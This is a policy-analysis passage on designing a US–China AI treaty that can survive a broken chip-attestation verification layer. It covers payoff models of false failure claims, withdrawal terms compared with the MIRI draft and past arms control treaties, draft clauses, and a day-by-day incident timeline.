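The United States and Russia each complained about restricted access before withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty. Members may restrict observation flights only for weather or safety, and may not declare any area off limits, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Moscow, over Kaliningrad and near two breakaway regions of Georgia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). Russia complained that the United States limited flights over Hawaii and the Aleutian Islands and how high Russian aircraft could fly, Janes (2020) reported.

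The United States left the Treaty on Open Skies on 22 November 2020, although many allies wanted it to stay (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*). The Biden administration later decided not to rejoin. Russia said that the American exit had upset the balance of interests, and it left on 18 December 2021 (Graef, *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*). The remaining members could continue without them. A two-party AI treaty would end if either party withdrew, so the parties need good ways to respond to partial failures without leaving.

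### Why a claim should bring inspection

Suppose a state wants to leave the example agreement. Being free of the limit is worth 30 units to it, even though its rival would be free too. If it makes a false claim, it loses 5 units through damage to its reputation. Inspecting the rival gains it 8 units, because it yields information and disrupts the rival's work, and being inspected loses it 8. These invented figures let us compare different rules.

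| What the claim brings | Payoff to a state that wants to leave |
|---|---|
| Suspension of the limit | 30 − 5 = 25 |
| Inspection of the rival only | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| Inspection of both states | 8 − 8 − 5 = −5 |
| Inspection of both states, when the claimant has a violation to hide | −5 − 20 = −25 |

The last row assumes a 50 per cent chance that inspectors find the violation, and a loss of 40 if they do. False claims are very attractive if a claim suspends the limit. If a claim instead leads to equal inspections of both states, the claimant would have done better to say nothing. Equal inspections also work when the flaw is genuine, because confirming it brings in more inspectors and doesn't release either state from the limit.

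The rule is less effective when one state depends much less on AI than the other. If hosting inspectors lowered the claimant's payoff by only 2 instead of 8, a false claim would leave it slightly ahead, with a payoff of 1. Checks should therefore disrupt ordinary work as little as possible, and compensating operators would reduce the damage a claimant could do to its rival.

### A state with good reason to be afraid

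The same rule could be unfair to a state that sincerely believes its rival is cheating. Suppose, as before, that a state loses 100 by obeying while its rival cheats, and 40 if the limit lapses and both race. Inspections add 8 to its losses. If they catch the rival, they stop the forbidden run early and reduce the loss of 100 to 20. The table compares random spot checks, which can catch about 95 per cent of forbidden runs, with monthly visits, which have about an 8 per cent chance of interrupting a 56-hour run.

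| Chance that the rival is cheating | Expected loss if the state obeys without inspections | Loss if both race | Expected loss with spot checks | Expected loss with monthly visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45 | 40 | 19 | 50 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 22 | 64 |
| 90% | 90 | 40 | 30 | 92 |

Even a state that is 90 per cent sure its rival is cheating does better with spot checks than with a race. Monthly visits leave it worse off than no inspections, because it pays for them and learns almost nothing. A state that is 60 per cent sure should prefer inspections to a race only if they catch at least 58 per cent of cheating. So the parties can reasonably refuse to release a state that fears its rival is cheating from the treaty only if they can offer it fast and effective checks.

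A state that suspects a hidden data centre would need a challenge inspection to be reassured, because spot checks cover only declared sites. Either the United States or China could block such an inspection under the MIRI draft's consensus rule. The draft should let a state demand one without its rival's consent.

The frightened state also needs a way out if the inspections fail. If they uncover a forbidden run, it can suspend the treaty for material breach. The treaty could give it the same right if the rival keeps inspectors out of a site and won't let them confirm from the power supply that the site is off. That right would depend on what the rival had observably done, so nobody would have to judge the frightened state's motives. A rival could still stage a minor obstruction to provoke a suspension it wanted, so only the obstructed state should have the right to suspend, and only after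 a short deadline, perhaps five days.

### Other safeguards

Several other rules would make false claims less useful, but they don't all work against the same abuse.

| Safeguard | Effect on an invented flaw | Effect on a genuine flaw used as an excuse | Cost to an honest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reproduction | Usually exposes it | None | Experts may fail to reproduce a real flaw |
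| Reciprocal measures | Make the claim less attractive | Make the excuse less attractive | It must open its own sites |
| Automatic expiry | Limits the disruption | None | It may have to report again with better evidence |
| Notice before withdrawal | Delays the exit | Delays the exit | It stays bound while its rival may be cheating |

The first notice of a flaw would freeze large training runs in both states. About 12 days later, the technical commission would know whether its experts can reproduce the flaw. If they can't, the claim should expire and the freeze should end. The freeze would cost each state up to $10 million a day, so a false claim would cost each of them up to $120 million.

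A state could keep its rival's large training runs frozen all year by filing a new claim every 12 days. After two unconfirmed claims within a year, the treaty could respond to the next one by freezing only the claimant's large training runs until a demonstration succeeds. A state with a real flaw to report would lose little by pausing its permitted runs for 12 days, though it would worry about what its rival was doing in the meantime.

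Later attempts to contain the INF dispute illustrate why reciprocal measures need careful terms. In a statement published by its embassy in Slovenia (2020), Russia offered mutual checks at American launcher sites in Europe and at Russian bases in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. PISM, a Polish research institute, objected in *Russian Proposal to Limit (U.S.) Missiles in Europe* that NATO could not have confirmed that the disputed missile was absent from the rest of European Russia. The United States had earlier offered inspections of its launcher sites, but Russia declined, according to The War Zone's *Putin Says He'll Limit Cruise Missile Deployments*.

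In January 2022 the United States offered to discuss letting Russia confirm that the sites in Romania and Poland held no Tomahawks. In return, it wanted similar access to two Russian missile bases that it would choose, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals* (2022). Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. Letting the inspecting state choose the bases is a better way to check a rival, because a state that chooses which of its own bases to open can move the missiles elsewhere. In an AI treaty, each state should choose which of the other's sites to visit, and the state claiming that a verification method has failed should open its own sites first.

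### Withdrawal clauses and the MIRI draft

A state that can't get out of the treaty by claiming a verification method has failed can still withdraw. The INF Treaty let a party leave if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. Many arms control treaties use similar wording, which leaves the decision to the departing state. A government could easily describe a broken verification method as such an event.

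The notice period is therefore the main restraint. It is 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, six months under the INF Treaty, and one year under the Outer Space Treaty. Article XV of the MIRI draft uses the same supreme-interests wording and requires 12 months' notice. During that year, an average site in the example agreement could reach the training limit more than 150 times, so the notice is of little use unless the limit and the inspections continue until the last day. The treaty should also bar parties from suspending their obligations at the start of the notice period, as both sides of the INF Treaty did in February 2019. Only a proven breach or obstructed inspections should allow suspension before the period ends.

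The MIRI draft also requires a departing state to give up its means of building dangerous AI. Before leaving, the state must either place all its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment under control approved by the executive council or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal provisions they found in earlier treaties. One of the example states would have to give up 2 million chips, which would cost about $60 billion to replace.

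A state that left would also remain subject to what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from sabotage to military strikes, if credible evidence showed it was trying to build superintelligence. That threat might deter a small country, but it is much less believable against the United States or China, since attacking either one's data centres could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

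Removing a departing state's chips makes sense in a large coalition, because the other members would still be bound. In a two-party treaty, the departing state would surrender its chips, the treaty would end, and its rival could train whatever it liked with its own 2 million chips. No government is likely to accept that, so the example agreement should require a year's notice with full inspections, but no surrender of chips.

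Scher and colleagues mention even stricter barriers. The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that could permanently turn them off, or use chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences. These would be especially risky after a verification failure. If the flaw let someone forge the commands, an attacker could shut down a whole country's AI, and if it let operators bypass the lock, the barrier would fail when it was most needed. Scher and colleagues also suggest keeping chips in a third country, which avoids this problem because it relies on guards and distance, but neither leading state would want to keep its most important computers abroad.

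### Whether a strict exit keeps states in

Strict exit terms can discourage states from joining. Suppose a state values a treaty at 50 but would lose 200 by surrendering its chips if it left. It should join only if it thinks the chance that it will ever want to leave is below 25 per cent. A state that expects the verification technology to break might put that chance at 30 per cent and refuse. If the treaty had a convincing plan for such a failure, the state might lower its estimate to 15 per cent and accept the same exit terms.

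Under the MIRI draft, refusing to join offers little protection, because non-members are also subject to Protective Actions. That pressure would work mainly on smaller countries, because either the United States or China could prevent the agreement from starting by refusing its terms.

A member state may respond to strict exit terms by cheating in secret, but easy terms don't prevent cheating either. Russia could have left the INF Treaty with six months' notice, but according to the American account it stayed while developing the 9M729 missile. Dan Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, thought Russia wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty during that time. Withdrawal terms can slow a state that leaves openly, but they do little against one that finds it more useful to stay and cheat.

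The parties can at least make departures easier to reverse. Article XII of the MIRI draft requires a state that takes a Protective Action to say publicly what it is targeting and under what conditions it will stop. The treaty could similarly require a withdrawing state to name the extraordinary event in its notice and say what would persuade it to stay. If the state asked for working chips and 30 clean inspections, its rival would have a year to provide them. Vague or impossible conditions would suggest that the state wanted to leave anyway, but the treaty should not penalize it on that suspicion.

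### Fear of being called insincere

Rules against false claims of failure can also deter honest states from reporting flaws. In the earlier model of disclosure, a state expected to lose 40 if it kept a flaw secret and 25 if it reported the flaw under a no-fault rule. Suppose the treaty adds a penalty of 60 for any claim that the commission can't reproduce, and the state's engineers estimate a 30 per cent chance of that happening. The penalty adds 18 to the expected loss from reporting, raising it to 43. This is more than the state expects to lose by staying silent, so it hides a flaw that is probably real.

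Late reports can also do harm. According to press accounts cited by the Congressional Research Service, the United States noticed suspicious Russian missile activity as early as 2008 but did not begin raising it with Russia until 2013. Russia had finished its test programme by 2015. In the example agreement, a false alarm would cost each state at most $120 million, while hiding a real flaw for another year would give a cheat time for many forbidden runs.

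Penalties should therefore apply only to proven fabrication, such as a doctored chip or a faked log, not to a report that turns out to be wrong. When the commission records a flaw as "not reproduced", it should keep the claimant's name confidential. If engineers report directly to the commission, their government doesn't have to vouch for a suspicion it can't yet prove. These reports should not count towards their government's limit of two unconfirmed claims, unless the government arranged them to get around that limit.

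## Draft clauses tested on one incident, from discovery to restoration

Published work on AI verification contains little treaty language for responding to a broken verification layer. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, divides AI agreements into rules, institutions and technical mechanisms, but assesses only the technical mechanisms. The clauses below are illustrations, and a real treaty would need definitions and annexes for each one. The last column lists the treaty, draft or rule that each clause partly follows.

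| Subject | Illustrative wording | Partly follows |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | A Party with good reason to suspect a flaw in a verification layer shall notify the Commission within 48 hours and send the technical details within seven days. Neither the flaw nor a prompt notice is evidence of a breach. | China's 2021 rule on reporting flaws |
| Confirmation | The Commission shall try to reproduce the flaw within five days of receiving the details, and a Party that stays away may not reject the result. If the attempt succeeds, the gravest grade that the evidence allows applies at once, and the Parties' experts have ten days to agree on a lower one. | Open Skies Treaty, Annex D |
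| Revocation | After a successful demonstration, the Commission shall reject attestations from the affected devices, back to the earliest date on which the attack could have worked. Revocation shall not disable any device, and no court may delay it. | Industry rules for web certificates |
| Interim restraint | From the first notice, neither Party shall allow training runs above 10^22 operations, and after a successful demonstration operators shall fit slow connections between chips. The limit of 10^24 operations stays in force, and a Party that observes it waives no rights. | Scher and colleagues, Article VII(4) |
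| Surge inspection | After a successful demonstration, each Party shall admit inspectors from the approved reserve to every affected site, without an annual limit. A site that refuses them shall shut down. | Scher and colleagues, Articles VII(1) and X(3) |
| Past compliance | The Commission shall report how much computing it cannot account for at each site, and may report that it can draw no conclusion. Evidence lost through a shared flaw shall not count against either Party. | INFCIRC/153, paragraph 19 |
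| Re-baselining | Each Party shall declare its chips again within 30 days of a critical grade, and its past training runs within 120 days. From the first notice, operators shall keep all logs, and shall move or scrap chips only in front of inspectors. | Scher and colleagues, Article V(5) to (7) |
| Restoration and expiry | The Commission shall accept a site's attestations again once independent testers have cleared the repair and the site has run for 30 days beside the substitute measures without an unexplained mismatch. The emergency measures at that site then end. | IAEA procedure for authorising equipment |

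The revocation clause has no precedent in a treaty, but web companies have a lot of practice with revocation. Mozilla's *CA/Responding To An Incident* gives certificate authorities 24 hours or five days to revoke a faulty certificate, depending on the fault, and grants no exceptions. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), the industry body that writes the rules, proposed that every authority keep a plan for mass revocation and test it each year. Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* adds outside assessors to check that the plan works. A participant in *MRSP 3.0*, a discussion of Mozilla's policy, objected that customers' contracts did not allow a company to revoke working certificates just for a drill. Drills would be easier for the treaty's commission because revocation would not disable any chips. It could revoke a few thousand certificates every year and restore them the next day.

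### The incident, day by day

Suppose engineers in State A discover the flaw in the attestation chips that both example states use. The flaw is in the system software, so an update can remove it. The timeline assumes that everyone meets every deadline.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | State A notifies the commission, which tells State B. Both states freeze training runs above 10^22 operations. |
| 7 | State A sends the technical details. |
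| 12 | A mixed team makes a chip attest that it is serving a chatbot while it trains a model. The commission rejects all attestations from such chips. Inspectors and slow connections go to the largest sites first. |
| 22 | The experts confirm the critical grade and find that the attack has worked for 14 months. Older attestations count as evidence again. A 90-day amnesty for correcting past declarations begins. |
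| 50 | Independent testers clear the update. Joint teams begin installing it and creating new keys, at 20 sites at a time. |
| 52 | New chip declarations are due. |
| 85 | The first 20 sites, ten in each state, finish their 30 days of parallel running and leave the emergency measures. |
| 90 | The confidential period ends, unless both states extend it. |
| 112 | The amnesty ends. |
| 142 | Declarations of past training runs are due. |
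| 150 | The teams finish the last of the 400 sites. |
| 180 | The last sites finish parallel running. |

The freeze would cost each state at most $1.3 billion, because 20 sites leave the freeze every five days from day 85. Switching off all the chips on the same schedule would cost nearly ten times as much.

The first 12 days are the weakest part of the timeline, because only the power sensors would back up the freeze and an average site could reach the training limit five times in that time.

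Staffing could also delay everything after day 55. At the peak, each state would have 60 sites in parallel running, and keeping two inspectors on duty at each site around the clock would take 600 inspectors. A state with a reserve of 200 could cover only 20 of its rival's sites at a time, and the last site would finish about a year after the first notice. Sites waiting their turn would rely on sealed slow connections and power readings.

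### Where the clauses collide

Keeping the flaw secret until engineers can repair it conflicts with revoking attestations on day 12. Once the commission rejects every attestation from a common chip, staff at hundreds of data centres will know something is wrong. In the DigiCert case, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned the public of possible disruption about a day after customers received their notices (*DigiCert Certificate Revocations*, 2024). Once word spreads, outsiders with good AI tools might find the flaw before most sites have the update.

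Revocation should still come first. Both states already know how to carry out the attack, so waiting would leave each relying on evidence the other could forge. The commission can name the affected chips without describing the attack. On day 90, 240 of the 400 sites would still lack the update, so the states would have good reason to extend the confidential period by two months.

Revocation also removes the most detailed monitoring just when the states need it. The chips should therefore keep attesting, and the commission should store their statements without treating them as proof. A careless cheat might still file a statement that contradicts the site's power readings.

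Certified test results raise a similar problem. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a system in which hardware certifies the results of checks on private software. If a flaw causes a platform version to be revoked, the certificates that depend on it fail, and someone must rerun the computations on a repaired platform. A treaty that used these certificates to show that models had passed safety tests could lose every certificate on day 12. Operators should keep the models, code and test data so they can repeat the tests at repaired sites.

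Revocation leaves a hospital's chips running, but the surge clause shuts down any site that refuses inspectors. A hospital could lose its AI services because its cloud company refused, and it would probably go to court. CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs* (2025) lists what an American judge considers before granting a temporary restraining order: irreparable harm, the likelihood of winning the case, the balance of hardship and the public interest. The judge may hear only one side. Alegeus, which Censys' *The DigiCert DCV Bug* (2024) describes as a financial technology company in healthcare, got its order about 20 hours after DigiCert's notice, even though it had accepted terms that allowed DigiCert to revoke, as DigiCert confirmed in the discussion below Rowley's report. A hospital would have a stronger claim of irreparable harm, so a contract would not be enough to protect the surge clause.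 Each state's law against court orders that block revocation should therefore also cover surge inspections, with the same right to compensation.

Patients would still need protection, so the advance list of essential systems should say why each one needs extra time and how long its repair would take. DigiCert had to ask operators of critical infrastructure for such details during the emergency. If a site then refused inspectors, the state could cut power to all of it except a separately metered room containing the listed systems. Together, these rooms would have to hold fewer than 260 H100-equivalents nationwide.

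The conflict between inspection and military secrecy is harder to resolve. If inspectors could visit a military data centre only once, to install slow connections and seals, they could not carry out daily spot checks. The site could never complete parallel running, because nobody could compare its attestations with independent results. It would have to keep the slow connections, and a government that wanted fast training there would have to admit inspectors. The treaty could limit how many sites are allowed this single-visit arrangement, but even one average site with fast connections is enough for a forbidden run.

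### Three ways the incident could go

The table shows what happens under each clause if the flaw is real and nobody exploited it, if the experts disagree about its scope, and if evidence emerges that State B already knew about the flaw.

| Clause | Nobody exploited it | Experts split | State B knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | State A reports without penalty | Same | State B has broken the 48-hour duty |
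| Confirmation | Critical grade on day 22 | Critical grade stays while a neutral panel reviews it | Critical grade stays |
| Revocation | 14 months of attestations lose their value | The earliest date that either side proposes applies | Same as if nobody exploited it |
| Interim restraint | Ends by day 180 | Continues until sites pass the restoration tests | Continues longer in State B |
| Surge inspection | Ends site by site | Full surge despite the dispute | More spot checks in State B |
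| Past compliance | Spot checks find nothing | Possibly no conclusion | Concealment proved, but not a forbidden run |
| Re-baselining | Both states file new declarations | Same | State B must also disclose who knew and when |
| Restoration | Complete by day 180 | Could stall | State B pays more of the cost |

If nobody exploited the flaw, the clauses work fairly well, although the commission can report only that it found no sign of cheating. If spot checks of past work came back clean, a suspicious government's estimate of the probability that its rival cheated would fall back from 23 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. But a government that distrusts the operators' records would remain unconvinced.

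A dispute between the experts does little harm at first, because the critical grade applies without their agreement. If State B's experts say that forgeries leave traces and State A's say they don't, surge inspection still goes ahead. The commission should keep both opinions on file. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) recommends this for evidence that passes between organisations that don't trust each other, and its proposed records attribute every statement to its source and preserve conflicting accounts.

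The commission might also be unable to judge the past 14 months. It could say so without accusing anyone, as the IAEA did in 2025 when it reported that it was "no longer able to draw a safeguards conclusion" for some states with an outdated protocol that limits its verification work.

The dispute becomes a serious problem when the states want to restore attestation. No test can prove that a chip is secure, so State B's experts could refuse to clear the repair and keep State A's training frozen indefinitely. The restoration clause therefore needs a default in favour of the repair. If the independent testers find no attack and parallel running goes well, the commission should readmit the site unless a state demonstrates a working attack. A state that was only stalling would have no attack to demonstrate. The drawback is that a state with a real attack might stay silent to use it later.

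Suppose that on day 70 an engineer from State B tells the commission that its intelligence service had found the flaw nine months before State A did. The past compliance clause would protect both states from the loss of evidence, even though State B could have prevented much of that loss by reporting the flaw. The clause should exclude any state that knew of the flaw and hid it. State B could also no longer use the amnesty for this concealment, because the engineer reported it first.

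Even then, State B's knowledge would not prove that it trained a forbidden model. With clean power readings, the earlier estimates put the chance that it did at about 29 per cent. If a well-prepared cheat could pass spot checks of past work 30 per cent of the time, clean checks would reduce that chance to about 11 per cent. State A could not ignore a chance of that size, but it would not support a finding of breach.

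If State A suspended the treaty immediately, it would lose its inspectors in State B when it most needed them, so a partial penalty seems better. Baker and colleagues suggest applying penalties in part, or with some probability, so that a state can't build up a serious violation from several ambiguous ones. State B could pay for the whole surge and keep its large training runs frozen until the inquiry closes. If inspectors later found a forbidden model, State A could suspend the treaty for material breach, but no clause could remove the knowledge State B had gained from the model. The clauses would also achieve little if the evidence came from a spy whom State A could not expose.

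### Readmitting a repaired layer

The closest precedent for approving verification equipment is in nuclear inspection, where the IAEA authorises equipment and software through a quality assurance procedure. Devices that work without an inspector present must meet extra requirements, including high reliability and a way to authenticate their data.

*Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, a 2017 paper from the American laboratory Sandia by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, describes the steps for authorising a new device, which can take several years. Prototypes undergo field tests at working nuclear facilities. Independent experts look for vulnerabilities, working through a different member state's support programme from the one developing the device. The paper recommends another review after any modification. The agency also tests equipment at its headquarters, typically for 90 days if the device will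 work unattended, because that is the usual interval between inspectors' visits.

The timeline is therefore optimistic in allowing 28 days between grading the flaw and clearing the update. That might be enough for a small software change if the commission already has a laboratory, the design documents and a team that knows the chips. A new chip would take much longer because testers would have to check that the manufactured chip matches its published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

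The commission could use four criteria for readmission:

- The original attack fails on about 300 repaired chips, drawn at random.
- A mixed team with full access to the design finds no other way to forge attestations in an agreed time.
- The site has installed exactly the version that the team tested, and every chip has a new key.
- Attestations match the inspectors' spot checks for 30 days.

Choosing the testers is awkward when the treaty has only two parties. If an American company writes the update, Chinese experts are the obvious independent reviewers, but they might find a flaw and report it only to their government. A mixed team with members from a neutral country would make a flaw harder to conceal. The commission should also get the software and its fingerprint through separate channels, which Haddal and colleagues recommend as protection against tampering during delivery.

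The 30-day period of parallel running follows the IAEA's reasoning and assumes that inspectors would later visit each site about once a month. At the rate of spot checks needed to catch a forbidden run, inspectors would make about 15,400 comparisons across the 400 sites. If all of them matched, the states could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one attestation in 5,000 was wrong in normal use. The states would learn much less about deliberate forgery from parallel running, because a cheat would wait until the inspectors had left, so the mixed team's attempts to break the chip matter more there.

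The host state also has to accept the replacement equipment. In 2021 someone damaged the IAEA's cameras at an Iranian centrifuge factory in Karaj, and Iran removed them. Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021) reported in December that Iran's conditions for replacements were an investigation of the alleged sabotage, a condemnation from the agency, and its own technical and security inspection of the cameras. New cameras did not restore the missing record, and Iran had still not agreed to let inspectors watch the new footage, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran style nuke monitoring camera*. An AI treaty should let the host examine replacement equipment, but only within a fixed time such as ten days, and should give inspectors access to the data on the day the equipment starts working.

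Who should pay depends on the kind of repair. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China fund the treaty's central body, but the draft does not provide for replacing defective chips. A joint fund could cover a software update, which is cheap. Replacing all the chips would cost about $120 billion. If chips last four years, though, operators would have replaced about 40 per cent of them during the 20-month programme anyway, so the extra cost would be at most $70 billion. A chip designer facing such a bill would fight every finding that its chip was broken, even if making it pay might seem fair. It would be simpler for each state to pay for its own chips, unless the other state had hidden the flaw.

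Other rules in the same draft could slow replacement. The executive council may limit the annual production of AI chips, every transfer needs 14 days' notice and approval, and defective chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. A treaty with similar rules should exempt replacements from the production limit but require a destruction certificate for each old chip. Without the certificates, a state could keep the old chips and have twice its declared capacity.

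Emergency powers at a site should end without a vote once the site meets the four criteria. The two states could agree to end them earlier, but requiring agreement in every case would let either state prolong them. The commission should publish a monthly list of the sites still under emergency measures and what remains to be done at each before the measures end. Otherwise, a temporary measure could easily become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

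### If nobody can repair the layer

Some flaws may last as long as the hardware, as TEE.fail probably will. Even after a successful repair, the parties still have to trust the chip maker, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a chip maker could help a spy agency certify a fake machine. The survey also describes ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that let attackers forge attestations using only software. After a second or third flaw, a state might reasonably conclude that on-chip attestation isn't worth restoring.

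New technology probably would not arrive in time to replace the broken method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the mechanisms best suited to treaty verification mostly still need research, and that those ready for use are less suitable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand covert cheating by a capable state. Adding it to existing chips might take another one to two years.

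The treaty should therefore set a decision date, perhaps 24 months after the critical grade. If repaired chips exist by then, any site that hasn't installed them should shut down. If none exist, the substitute measures should become the treaty's ordinary verification system, because shutting down all 400 sites would penalise operators for something they can't fix.

That system would need changes to last for years. Network taps are one option, since Baker and colleagues note that some versions could be added to insecure chips already in use. The states could also move their chips into fewer buildings. With 50 sites in each state instead of 200, round-the-clock inspection would take about 500 people per state rather than 2,000. But each site would hold four times as many chips and could reach the training limit in 14 hours, so inspectors would have to spot-check them four times as often.

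The states could also adopt a cruder treaty that replaces the limit on training with a cap on the number of chips each may own, which inspectors can check by counting. This would restrict ordinary uses of AI as well as dangerous ones, and a state with fewer chips might welcome it more than its rival. If the two states can't agree on any change, the inspectors and slow connections should stay, and a state that finds them intolerable can give a year's notice and leave.
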